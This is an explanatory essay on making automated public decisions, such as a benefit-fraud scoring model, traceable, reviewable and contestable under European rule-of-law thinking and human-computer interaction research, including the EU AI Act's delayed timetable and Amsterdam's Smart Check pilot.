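# Designing AI Systems for Democratic Oversight, the Rule of Law and Traceable Decisions

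## What courts, legislatures and the public need from an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. Public bodies and companies use them in welfare, housing, credit, immigration and hiring. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

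The decision subject is the person a decision is about. Overseers are the courts, legislatures, audit offices, regulators, ombudsmen, journalists and citizens who may also check the decision, or the system behind it, from outside. They can do so only if the people who built and run the system made checking possible, because facts that were never recorded can't be recovered later. Designers who take on this work draw on a European tradition that starts from the rule of law and on research in human-computer interaction, which studies how people understand and use computer systems.

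### An invented example

In this invented case, a city receives 20,000 applications for housing benefit a year. A predictive model scores each application from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an error, and the city holds payment on every application that scores above 0.60. In one year it holds payment on 1,500 applications, of which 1,050 contain an error and 450 do not. Ms A sent in one of the 450. She correctly declared a monthly income of €1,510, but a register lists it as €1,150, with two digits swapped, so her application scores 0.64. With the right figure it would have scored 0.31, and the city would have paid her.

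Developers train a model of this kind on past applications that officials have already checked and marked as containing an error or not. These applications are the training data. A learning procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until it tends to give high scores to applications with errors and low scores to those without. The model then scores a new application using a fixed list of facts, called inputs, such as declared income, rent and household size. Ms A's score shows how closely her application resembles past applications with errors, and is not a finding that hers contains one.

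The model scores each application, and the city holds back money when the score is above a threshold the city has chosen. It could have chosen 0.70, which would have spared Ms A but would probably also have let through some applications with real errors. Developers retrain models on newer data from time to time, and each new version may score the same application differently, so anyone checking Ms A's score two years later has to know which version produced it.

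Seven in ten of the held applications did contain an error, and a better model might raise that share. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that accuracy alone would not make people accept such a system. People also ask whether those in charge follow rules that the public recognises, give reasons that people can follow and offer a way to challenge the result. Abiri's claim is about what people accept as rightful, which may differ from what is right. Part of the support comes from social media platforms, which lost public trust even though they widened access to speech, but platforms are quite different from a benefits office. Abiri also cites more relevant research on procedural justice, which shows that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority explains them in terms they can understand.

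### What the rule of law requires

The rule of law requires that those who hold public power stay within rules and that someone independent can check whether they did. The Venice Commission's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) divides the idea into seven benchmarks, from legality to constitutional review, and includes questions about AI under several of them. The Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, offers the checklist as a non-binding guide for assessing a country.

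A public authority may act only within the powers that the law gives it, and the Venice Commission holds that law must regulate any use of AI by public authorities. The city therefore needs a legal basis for withholding a benefit on suspicion and for comparing applications with the register. People must also be able to find the rules and foresee how officials will apply them. If an AI tool takes the decision, people must be able to know that and foresee what outcomes the tool may produce. Predictive models make this difficult. Ms A could have read the whole housing-benefit law without foreseeing the hold, because it resulted from patterns in other people's old applications and from a register entry that she had perhaps never seen.

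The authority also owes Ms A reasons. Where an AI system plays a prominent part, the Venice Commission wants a clear explanation of why the system made its recommendation, because people can complain only about reasons they have received and understood. It also wants to know which parts of the decision came from the system and which from people, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. In Ms A's case, at least three bodies could be responsible: the office that keeps the register, the supplier of the model and the city that held the money.

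Equal treatment means that authorities treat like cases alike unless they can objectively justify a difference. A neighbour with the same income, rent and household as Ms A but a correct entry in the register gets paid, though nothing in the benefit rules distinguishes the two. One swapped pair of digits is hardly discrimination. But if wrong entries were more common for, say, people who change jobs often, the holds would fall on that group year after year, and nobody could see this from a single file.

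Finally, Ms A must be able to take the dispute to a court that is independent of the city and able to find out what happened.

### What democratic oversight requires

The rule of law limits power, and democracy concerns who directs it. Caputo divides accountability in the same way, into legality and democratic control. Democratic control of automated decisions means that elected bodies set the rules, can see how officials apply them, and can change the rules.

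Legislatures cannot write every detail themselves. The Venice Commission accepts that they delegate, for reasons such as expertise and speed, provided the delegation is explicit and specific and matters important to society normally stay in statute. The threshold of 0.60 shows how easily a matter of some importance can be decided outside a statute. An official may have picked it, or the company that sold the model may have set it as the default. Yet it determines how many people wait for their money so that the city can catch a given number of errors. How much waiting is justified to catch an error is a political judgement that no calculation can settle, and elected members usually expect to make such judgements, or at least to know about them.

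A new model version can also change who waits without anyone amending a rule. Caputo proposes that American administrative law define when an update amounts to amending the rule that the system applies, so that the agency would have to go through a public procedure before making such an update.

### What each overseer has to find out

The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which someone explains and justifies their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) take five such forums from Bovens (elected representatives, courts, auditors and regulators, professional peers, and the public) and point out that each needs different information about the same system. The table applies this to the benefit example, with the decision subject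 added at the top.

| Who checks | Main question | What they need | In the benefit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | Why did this happen to me, and is it correct? | Notice that a system played a part, the facts it used, the reasons and a route to object | The register's income figure beside the one she declared |
| Court | Was this decision lawful? | The record from the time of the decision: inputs, score, model version, what officials did, legal basis | Whether the city could rely on the register without checking it |
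| Legislature | Does the policy work, and do we still want it? | Patterns across all cases, and the choices behind the system | Who the 450 wrongly held applicants are, and why the threshold is 0.60 |
| Audit office | Are the city's own figures and controls sound? | Access to the system, its test results and a sample of cases | How many errors the city missed among the payments it did not hold |
| Regulator or ombudsman | Does the same fault recur? | Complaints, corrections and documents about the system | Other applicants with wrong register entries |
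| Journalists and citizens | What does the city run, and with what effect? | Published descriptions and figures without personal data | That the city scores applications, and how often it holds payment wrongly |

A court can review much of an automated decision without examining the model's internal workings. In English administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues describe it, judges mostly ask whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. The decision-maker must consider all relevant information, disregard irrelevant information and not rely on incorrect facts. A reviewer can test this by looking at the factors the designers selected, the training data, the data entered in the case and how officials used the output. Income is plainly relevant to housing benefit, and the figure for Ms A was plainly false, so a judge would need the input data more than the formula.

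A legislature learns little from one such case. It needs totals, but the obvious ones can mislead. The city found 1,050 errors among the held applications but did not check the other 18,500. The model caught about 84 per cent of all errors if 200 of those unchecked applications contained errors, but only about 17 per cent if 5,000 did. An audit office with access to the system and the files can estimate the true share by checking a random sample of the paid applications. Audit offices have begun to write such needs down. *From Principles to Practice* (2024), an overview of AI rules, notes that the US Government Accountability Office advises organisations to document what their monitoring finds and how they correct it.

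Disclosing everything to everyone would not meet these needs. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can hide a process as effectively as secrecy can. They want information to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum that receives it. Caputo gives an example that did not involve AI, the recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles. To change one number, the agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Each step was meant to serve accountability, but Caputo argues that decades of adding such steps have made government harder for outsiders to understand.

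### Five properties that people often confuse

**Traceability** means that someone can follow a decision back to the data, rules, model version and people that produced it. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends it to how a system came about and for what purpose. The path of the data matters most to Ms A. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes recording where data came from, who passed it on and how they processed it. With such records, an official could trace her score to the register entry, and perhaps to the office that typed it. But a trace does not show whether a decision was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering, makes this point about technical standards, some of which define traceability as if it included a reason for each element, although a trace does not show whether that reason is good. The city could fully trace Ms A's score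 back to her recorded income and still not notice that the income was wrong.

**Transparency** means making information about a system or a decision available to outsiders. If the city published the model's source code, Ms A, or someone helping her, might work out that income matters. She would not discover that the register has her income wrong, because the code contains no data about her. Conversely, officials may be able to trace every score without showing outsiders anything. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not obtain information on how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party supplied the system and intellectual property rights protected it.

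**Explanation**, in the legal sense, means giving the person reasons that connect the facts of the case with the rule that applies. Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019), in *What's in the Box?*, distinguish this from mathematical transparency, the ability to see how an algorithm reached its output. In their example, Denmark offers a benefit to parents who care at home for a child with a serious, chronic or long-term illness. An authority that refuses the benefit has to relate the child's illness to what the statute means by "serious". For Ms A, a useful letter would state both income figures, explain that the city held the payment because they differ, and cite the rule that allows this. She could reply the same day. The city could write this letter without any record of the model version or of who chose the threshold, so it can explain a decision even when traceability is poor.

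**Reviewability** means that the records cover the whole decision process, human and technical, well enough for an overseer to judge whether it was lawful. It includes most of traceability, plus records such as the minutes of the meeting where 0.60 was chosen and the instructions to staff who handle held cases. It does not depend on explanation. Cobbe and colleagues derive the idea from English administrative law, under which courts review decisions even though decision-makers have no general duty to give reasons. A reviewable decision can still be wrong, and a complete and honest record of Ms A's case would document a mistake. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, separates the adequacy of a record from the merits of the decision, and adds that the record should date from the time of the decision because readers cannot tell a later account from a rationalisation.

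**Contestability** means that people can dispute a decision or a system and get a real response. A system can offer this without explaining its decisions or correcting its errors. If the city ran a telephone line whose staff released any held payment on proof of income, Ms A would get her money without learning why she had lost it. The register would stay wrong, and the model might flag her again the next year. A decision can also be recorded without being contestable. Brandes notes that a record is a precondition for contesting a decision, but a record alone does not give people a right to contest it or a procedure for doing so.

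*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in North Carolina, based on interviews with nine members of the state's AI council and a review of 49 governance documents from 19 states. For North Carolina's own AI systems, the duties that keep the state informed about what it runs were in force, while the AI-specific protections for challenge and correction were still advisory. One state framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but expressly creates no enforceable right. Under such a rule, if a city failed to notify Ms A, it would have broken its instructions, but she could not enforce them. The evidence comes from documents and interviews, mostly about one state, so it does not establish how residents fared in practice.

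Gaikwad and colleagues trace how United States federal policy on agencies' use of AI has changed. Agencies have had to list their AI uses since 2020. A 2024 memorandum added notice, opt-out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and opt-out. Appeal loses much of its value without notice, because people who do not know that a model scored their application have little reason to question the score.

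## The European rule-of-law approach

Under the European approach, the law should shape a system that makes decisions about people before anyone builds it. Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official who had led the work on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, made the political case for this view. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt worked out what it requires of designers. The EU then included such design duties in its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation of 46 states, drew up a treaty on AI.

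### Nemitz's case against relying on ethics codes

Nemitz (2018), in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, begins with the companies that develop AI, chiefly Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. They can afford to influence politics and to buy promising start-ups. Citizens increasingly get their political news through these companies' services, and candidates cannot campaign without using those services. The companies hold detailed profiles of individuals and dominate the costly work of turning AI research into products. Nemitz argues that these powers should be considered together, because AI will strengthen the position these few companies already hold through their money, data and control of public debate.

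According to Nemitz, these firms also have a record of avoiding responsibility. In *Google Spain*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2014, Google denied that running a search engine amounted to processing personal data. Nemitz reads this as a claim that the company had no control over an automated selection. The court rejected Google's argument, and Nemitz treats the judgment as the leading authority against shifting responsibility onto an algorithm. By that reasoning, the city could not answer Ms A by saying that the model was responsible.

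Ethics codes do not solve the problem, because no parliament adopts them and no court can enforce them. Nemitz accuses the companies of delaying legislation by financing work on AI ethics. The article is an opinion piece and gives little evidence of their motives, but the case against ethics codes does not depend on those motives. If the city's supplier signed a code and then ignored it, Ms A could do nothing.

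Nemitz proposes two tests for whether an AI problem needs a new law. The first is the principle of essentiality, a constitutional rule that parliament itself must legislate on matters that concern fundamental rights or are important to the state. The second is whether existing law already deals with the problem. Nemitz saw no need for new law on AI that processes personal data, because the GDPR covered it. But no law required machines that take part in political debate to identify themselves, and Nemitz wanted one. The AI Act has since required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

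Opponents of legislation objected that law is too slow for technology and too imprecise for engineers. Nemitz answers that general wording allows a law to last, because judges can apply it to techniques its drafters never saw. The GDPR's definition of personal data, for instance, covers more material as software becomes able to identify people from behind by their build and movements. Democratic compromise also produces imprecise wording, and the legislators who negotiated the GDPR faced nearly 4,000 proposed amendments.

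The principle of essentiality fits a benefits office much better than the argument about concentrated power, because withholding housing benefit affects people's rights whoever wrote the software. The argument about concentrated power fits badly because the city's supplier might be a small firm with no influence on public debate.

### Rule of law by design, and three levels of assessment

Nemitz calls the remedy "rule of law, democracy and human rights by design". He wants programmers to consider from the start how a program could affect these principles, just as an architect works to the building code from the first drawing. Software that decides cases, or prepares decisions, contains rules and applies them. Like a statute, it should therefore respect fundamental rights, come out of a legitimate procedure, and be clear and proportionate to its purpose. The city's threshold of 0.60 would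 be unlikely to meet the procedural requirement if it were merely the vendor's default setting. Nemitz also concludes from the duty to give reasons that a public authority may not use a program whose decisions nobody can explain.

To put this into practice, Nemitz proposes compulsory impact assessments at three levels:

- **Parliament** examines a high-risk technology, ideally before anyone deploys it, to find out whether it touches essential interests and what legislation it needs. European parliaments have a long tradition of such technology assessments.
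- **Developers and users** assess what their own system does to democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights, even if it processes no personal data. Legislation sets the standards, and public authorities check compliance and punish failures. If government uses the system, the assessment becomes public, and in high-risk cases the authority adds its own assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
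- **The individual** has a right to an explanation of how the system works, what logic it follows and how its use affects them.

In the benefit example, the national parliament would decide whether cities may score applications at all. The supplier and the city would study how wrongly holding a payment affects a tenant with rent due, and Ms A would learn how the score affected her payment. "Impact assessment" is a loose term for this last level, because Ms A would receive information without assessing anything.

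### Hildebrandt's legal protection by design

Nemitz writes more about what the law should demand of software than about how software can leave room for legal argument. Hildebrandt takes up the second problem in *Legal Protection by Design*, asking designers to build into computer systems the protection that fundamental rights and the checks and balances of the rule of law already give people through written law. The values come from legislation and democratic participation, whereas in "ethics by design" designers may choose the values themselves.

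Hildebrandt contrasts legal protection by design with "legal by design", in which programmers translate a legal rule into code so that compliance becomes automatic. Suppose a statute let the city withhold benefits from applicants who misstate their income. A programmer could write a rule that blocks payment whenever the declared income differs from the register. Ms A misstated nothing, but the program would block her every time because the programmer treated any difference from the register as a misstatement.

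A better programmer might avoid that mistake, but Hildebrandt's objection would remain. Someone has to interpret legal norms to apply them, and the person affected must be able to argue for another interpretation, if necessary before a court. For Hildebrandt, a law that nobody can disobey is "not law but discipline or administration". COHUBICOL's *Conclusions*, from Hildebrandt's research project on law and computing, adds that an independent court also has to bring disputes to an end.

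A trained model such as the city's poses a different problem from coded rules because it predicts a result without giving arguments, so Ms A has no interpretation to dispute. Hildebrandt therefore treats testability as a precondition for contesting a system's output, and a legal requirement to use open-source software is one way to make testing possible. Default settings should also include procedural checks, such as a search for bias in the training data. In the city's case, an independent expert could submit two test applications that differ only in the register's income figure. The scores of 0.64 and 0.31 would show that the €360 difference in income had determined the result, and Ms A could take that finding to court.

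Nemitz praises technology-neutral law, but Hildebrandt replies that a new technology can erode an existing right without anyone repealing it, so legislators sometimes need rules specific to that technology to keep the protection as strong as it was. The AI Act is one such technology-specific law.

Legal protection by design remains mostly a research programme. Hildebrandt's project set out to develop examples through thought experiments, without building applications, so it provides no evidence that such designs help people in practice.

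### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

Hildebrandt saw early legal versions of the idea in Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires data protection by design and by default, and in the draft AI Act, which required providers to build in human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules are due to apply in stages. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act now bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses are legal under strict conditions, and other uses carry lighter duties or none.

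High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, among them hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, so it covers the city's model.

The provider, the body that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service, has the heaviest duties. It must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. It must also give the deployer, the body that uses the system, instructions explaining what the system can and cannot do. Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and signs a declaration that the system meets them. Afterwards, it must monitor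 the system in use, correct faults and report serious incidents.

The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the logs, tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and assign competent people to oversee the system. A public body must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and register its use in an EU database. If the city's own staff built the model, the city would be both provider and deployer.

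National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. They can demand documents, order corrections and take a system off the market. The Act works largely like product-safety law, in which companies answer to a regulator more than to the people their products affect. Ms A would get notice, a right to an explanation of the system's role if the decision affected her seriously enough, and a right to complain to the authority. The authority could act against the system but would not rule on her benefit, so she would have to rely on national administrative law to get the money. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need an external assessor, so the supplier of the benefit model would do its own assessment before release.

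### Technical standards and the postponed timetable

The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. European standards organisations draft them at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Providers may prove compliance in other ways, but then they must work out for themselves what "appropriate" means. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

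The shortage of standards was a main reason the European Union postponed its rules on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the delay. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted it because the process had several steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and the regulation was signed on 8 July, the date in its title. The Official Journal published the text on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply.

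| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for Annex III uses, such as public benefits (originally 2 August 2026) |
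| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system counts as older if it was put on the market or into service before the rules for its group began to apply. The Act covers older systems only if their design changes significantly after that date, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. One copy supplied before the date is enough for a design to count as older, so a supplier that lawfully sold its benefit model to a single city before December 2027 can keep selling the same design to others under the same rules.

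### Did the delay weaken the Act?

The European Union maintains that the changes do not lower the level of protection. It argues that applying the rules without standards, guidance or functioning national authorities would have raised costs and put effective application at risk. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in places. It added the ban on generating sexual images without consent and gave the Commission's AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine the companies it supervises. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The city could use this power to check whether wrong holds affect one ethnic group more often. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it a mistake to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause.

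Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that little of substance changed, and regrets it. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because the legislators gained time but left the burden in place. Nemitz, by contrast, sees a danger in regulating too little. In a recent co-written book, Nemitz blames three decades of under-regulation for today's concentrations of wealth and power, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*.

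For people in Ms A's position, the delay matters most. Under the old timetable, a model that a city first used in March 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. It now counts as an older system, and if its design stays the same, the city and the supplier have until August 2030 to comply. At 450 wrong holds a year, the Act's high-risk rules may not cover about 1,500 applicants whom they would have covered under the old timetable. The rules would not have prevented all of these holds, and the GDPR and administrative law apply throughout.

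Some duties also became lighter. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but only to take measures that support such knowledge. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must ask the market surveillance authority for documents kept under the Act, although they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The main duties on high-risk systems remain, so the Act is weaker chiefly because it will protect fewer people before 2030. Those duties could also be delayed again, since most of the missing standards had not appeared by October 2026.

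### The Council of Europe's convention and HUDERIA

The AI Act binds companies and public bodies directly, whereas the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that join it. Those states must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they may choose how. Where a system significantly affects human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and must have a way to complain. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other private bodies, each state may apply the convention's obligations or take other appropriate measures. Ukraine has chosen the second option, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Activities that protect national security are exempt.

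Albania signed the convention on 15 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include every member of the G7. The convention was not yet in force in the summer of 2026, when only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and enters into force after a further three months. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member state.

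The convention requires states to ensure that risks are identified and reduced, and the Council of Europe offers a voluntary method for this, HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment). An organisation first analyses the context in which it wants to use a system, to see whether the risks justify a full assessment. It then consults the people the system may affect. Next it estimates how severe and how likely each possible harm is, how many people it would affect and whether it could be undone. It then plans how to prevent or reduce the harms and provide remedies, and it repeats the assessment as the system or its context changes.

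Asking whether a harm can be undone would be especially useful for the city. A tenant who loses a flat while waiting for a late payment does not get it back when the money arrives, even though the delay itself looks easy to put right. HUDERIA comes close to the assessment that Nemitz wanted from developers and users, but without the sanctions he thought necessary.

### Almada's objection that designers become rule-makers

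Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, raises an objection to design duties in general. The law orders designers to build something into a system, and the system then constrains everyone who uses it or is affected by it. To build it, the designers have to decide what the law means. One of Almada's examples is the accuracy duty in the draft AI Act. One designer may build the most accurate model possible, while another accepts a little less accuracy for a model that officials can understand. Both may comply, but the two systems will treat people differently.

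Almada argues that putting rules into code, which some scholars hope will end arbitrary decisions by officials, allows designers to make arbitrary decisions instead. These designers are unelected and follow none of the procedures that give a legislature its authority.

The problem grows with time because a court can give an old statute a new meaning without changing its wording, while code keeps applying its author's reading until somebody rewrites it. Rewriting it can be difficult, because large systems in banking or public administration may run for decades on components that their operators cannot change, and the people who understood them retire. Even a replacement often copies what the old system did. If a court ruled that a mismatch with the register does not prove that an applicant misstated their income, officials could follow the ruling the next day, but the program in the earlier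 example would keep blocking payments until a programmer found and changed the rule.

A trained model may contain no explicit rule for interpreting the law, because part of the interpretation comes from the training data. If officials used to mark late paperwork as an error, the model will have learned to give high error scores to applicants who resemble those who filed late. To correct this, the developers would have to relabel the old cases and retrain the model.

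Almada wants legislators to keep design duties. Small systems make little hard to change, and stability can be a virtue, as it is in constitutions. Regulators can require quality management that keeps a system in line with the law, and they can order the recall of systems that nobody can repair. Design duties can also make later changes easier. Modular software lets engineers alter one part without disturbing the rest, and automatic logs help them find the source of a fault. The city could keep its threshold and its rule on income mismatches in a separate file, so that its lawyers can read them and have them changed.

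Hildebrandt's distinction offers another reply to Almada's objection, which applies most strongly to software that automatically enforces a single reading of the law. Legal protection by design requires that people can dispute that reading in court. But Ms A's victory in court would help other applicants only if someone then changed the system. Nemitz would limit designers' freedom through assessment standards set in legislation and checked by public authorities. Harmonised standards under the AI Act partly serve this purpose. They shift some of the interpretation from individual programmers to committees of technical experts, many of them from industry, who are also unelected.

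Almada also considers participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help to design it. They could correct a designer's reading of the law before it goes into the code. Almada notes that few software projects work this way, and doubts that those that do could represent people who will live with the system decades later.

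## The human-computer interaction approach, and how the two compare

Participatory design is an established method in human-computer interaction research, a field that draws on computer science and the social sciences. Researchers in this field observe people who use a system or are affected by its decisions, build prototypes, and test whether a change in the design helps. When the city held Ms A's payment, a lawyer could establish that she had a right to object, while a human-computer interaction researcher would want to know whether she noticed that right, understood the letter and managed to object before her rent was due.

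### How the research works

Ben Shneiderman, an early researcher in the field, started out in mathematics and physics and learned experimental methods from a psychologist. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he describes combining laboratory experiments with usability studies, which test how well people can use a product, and case studies that follow people at their own work for weeks. When no working system exists, researchers may make a film depicting an imagined one and interview people about it, as the design researcher Kars Alfrink did with cars that scan number plates for parking enforcement.

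Tests of this kind can show that designers' assumptions are wrong. In Amsterdam, 452 public charging stations for electric cars adjust their speed automatically, such as by charging faster when solar power is available. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) describes a prototype screen that told drivers why their car was charging at a given speed. The project's experts expected drivers to use these explanations to judge whether the system was fair, and to act on that judgement. In field tests, drivers were largely indifferent to the automation and found the explanations a burden. They began to question the system only when something was at stake, as with a rule that gave shared cars priority. Some saw little point in an explanation if they could not override the result. Most said that if they disagreed with a decision, they would charge somewhere else rather than try to change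 the policy.

The drivers were mostly well educated and had little to lose, so benefit applicants might react differently. Applicants would also have fewer options, since Ms A cannot take her application to another benefits office. Alfrink concluded that explanations need to come with ways for people to respond.

### Alfrink's framework for contestable AI

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) describes such channels in a framework for designers. It defines a contestable system as one that responds to human intervention throughout its life, including during development. On this view, Ms A should be able to dispute the decision to hold her payment, and she or others should be able to dispute the threshold, the use of the register and the choice to score applications at all.

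To build the framework, the researchers screened 2,707 publications and kept the 19 that discussed practical ways of making systems contestable. They grouped what they found into five features of a system and a set of practices for developing it.

| Feature | What it involves | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone, such as a second, independent system that checks decisions and passes disagreements to a person | Developers, to constrain the system |
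| Interactive controls | Ways to correct or override an output, or to add missing information | Officials who operate the system, and sometimes decision subjects |
| Explanations | An account of how the decision came about, why it is justified and how to contest it | Mainly decision subjects, but also officials |
| Intervention requests | A channel for asking a person to review a decision and for exchanging arguments with that person | Decision subjects, and others on their behalf |
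| Tools for scrutiny | Documents and figures about the whole system, such as a comparison with human decision-makers | Decision subjects and outside bodies |

The practices cover every phase of the system's life. Before the city buys or builds anything, it should assess possible harms and make contestability a condition for accepting the finished product. While developers design the model and choose its training data, they should invite the people it will affect to argue about how the data represent them. As they build the system, the developers should test it with these people, if necessary in a trial under real conditions. After release, the city should monitor results for unfairness and treat corrections and appeals as signs of possible faults. In every phase, the city should teach users the system's limits and allow outside bodies to inspect it.

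Alfrink calls the arguments during design "agonistic", after a political theory that accepts conflict as a normal part of democracy. Officials and benefit recipients may never agree on whether 0.60 is the right threshold, but they do need to agree on a procedure for settling the matter, and any settlement remains open to challenge. Alfrink sees a risk that careless designers will use such procedures to avoid responsibility and leave it to others to complain, and therefore wants designers to account for the decisions that led to a dispute.

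The framework rests on few sources, many of which proposed ideas without trying them out, and the researchers had not tested it when they published it. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) describes how they later turned their guidance into an infographic. In five workshops, 18 practitioners used it to redesign an existing public system and produced ten concept designs. These were early sketches, so nobody yet knows whether the redesigned systems would help the people subject to them.

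### Shneiderman's human-centred AI

Alfrink focuses mainly on the decision subject, while Shneiderman pays more attention to the people who operate a system. A well-known scale from 1978 has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. It implies that people must lose control as automation increases. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and encourages designers to aim for high levels of both. A digital camera automates a great deal, yet the user still gets the picture they want. Some devices, such as airbags, must act too quickly for human control, but a benefits office has time for it. The city could let the model compare thousands of files and have an official make each decision to hold a payment. In Ms A's case, the official would see both of her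 income figures.

In *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2020) gives 15 recommendations, grouped by who has to act. The team that builds a system should keep audit trails, test for errors and bias, and design interfaces that explain results. The organisation needs a safety culture in which managers commit to safety, staff report failures and near misses, and internal boards review them. Oversight of the whole industry should come from independent bodies, including regulators, external auditors, insurers that compensate for failures, and civil society groups.

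The audit trails follow the example of flight recorders, which let investigators reconstruct an accident. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be the decision log, the record a system makes automatically each time it handles a case. A near miss might be a case where an official notices a wrong register entry just before holding a payment. If officials had reported such cases and someone had collected the reports, the city might have discovered the register's errors before Ms A applied.

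Shneiderman credits flight recorders with much of the improvement in aviation safety. Everyone notices a plane crash, and investigators then look for the recorder, but a benefits office may learn that it wrongly held a payment only if the applicant complains. A city that keeps excellent logs therefore still has to search them for failures. Shneiderman proposes reviewing overall patterns as well as single failures, which would help if the city also checked a sample of cases in which nobody had complained.

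### Amsterdam asks benefit recipients about a fraud model

Participatory design can take the form of workshops, such as those in Finland where residents discussed what would make a public AI service trustworthy. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), their wishes for human review and a say over their data shaped the resulting design guidelines.

Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about a model it was already developing. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. Work on it began in 2019, and in autumn 2021 city staff presented it to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review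 and the newspaper Trouw, describes what followed.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and it objected to using age as a risk factor. The city dropped age and some other variables but continued. Two months later, tests of the first model showed that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After the developers changed how much weight past cases carried in the training data, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

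In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the journalists, it flagged more people instead of fewer and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. But the city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination, and the alderman responsible ended the pilot in November 2023. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

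The council's advice improved the list of variables, and its warning about discrimination proved reasonable, but the council did not persuade the city to stop before the pilot. Ending Smart Check did not bring fair treatment either, because the city went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Whether participation shifts power

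Critics have long warned that consultation can make a decision look legitimate while those in charge keep all the power. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, apply this criticism mainly to AI companies. They quote Sherry Arnstein's 1969 argument that participation allows powerholders "to claim that all sides were considered" and still preserve the status quo. Companies often decide who takes part, which questions are open and which recommendations are feasible.

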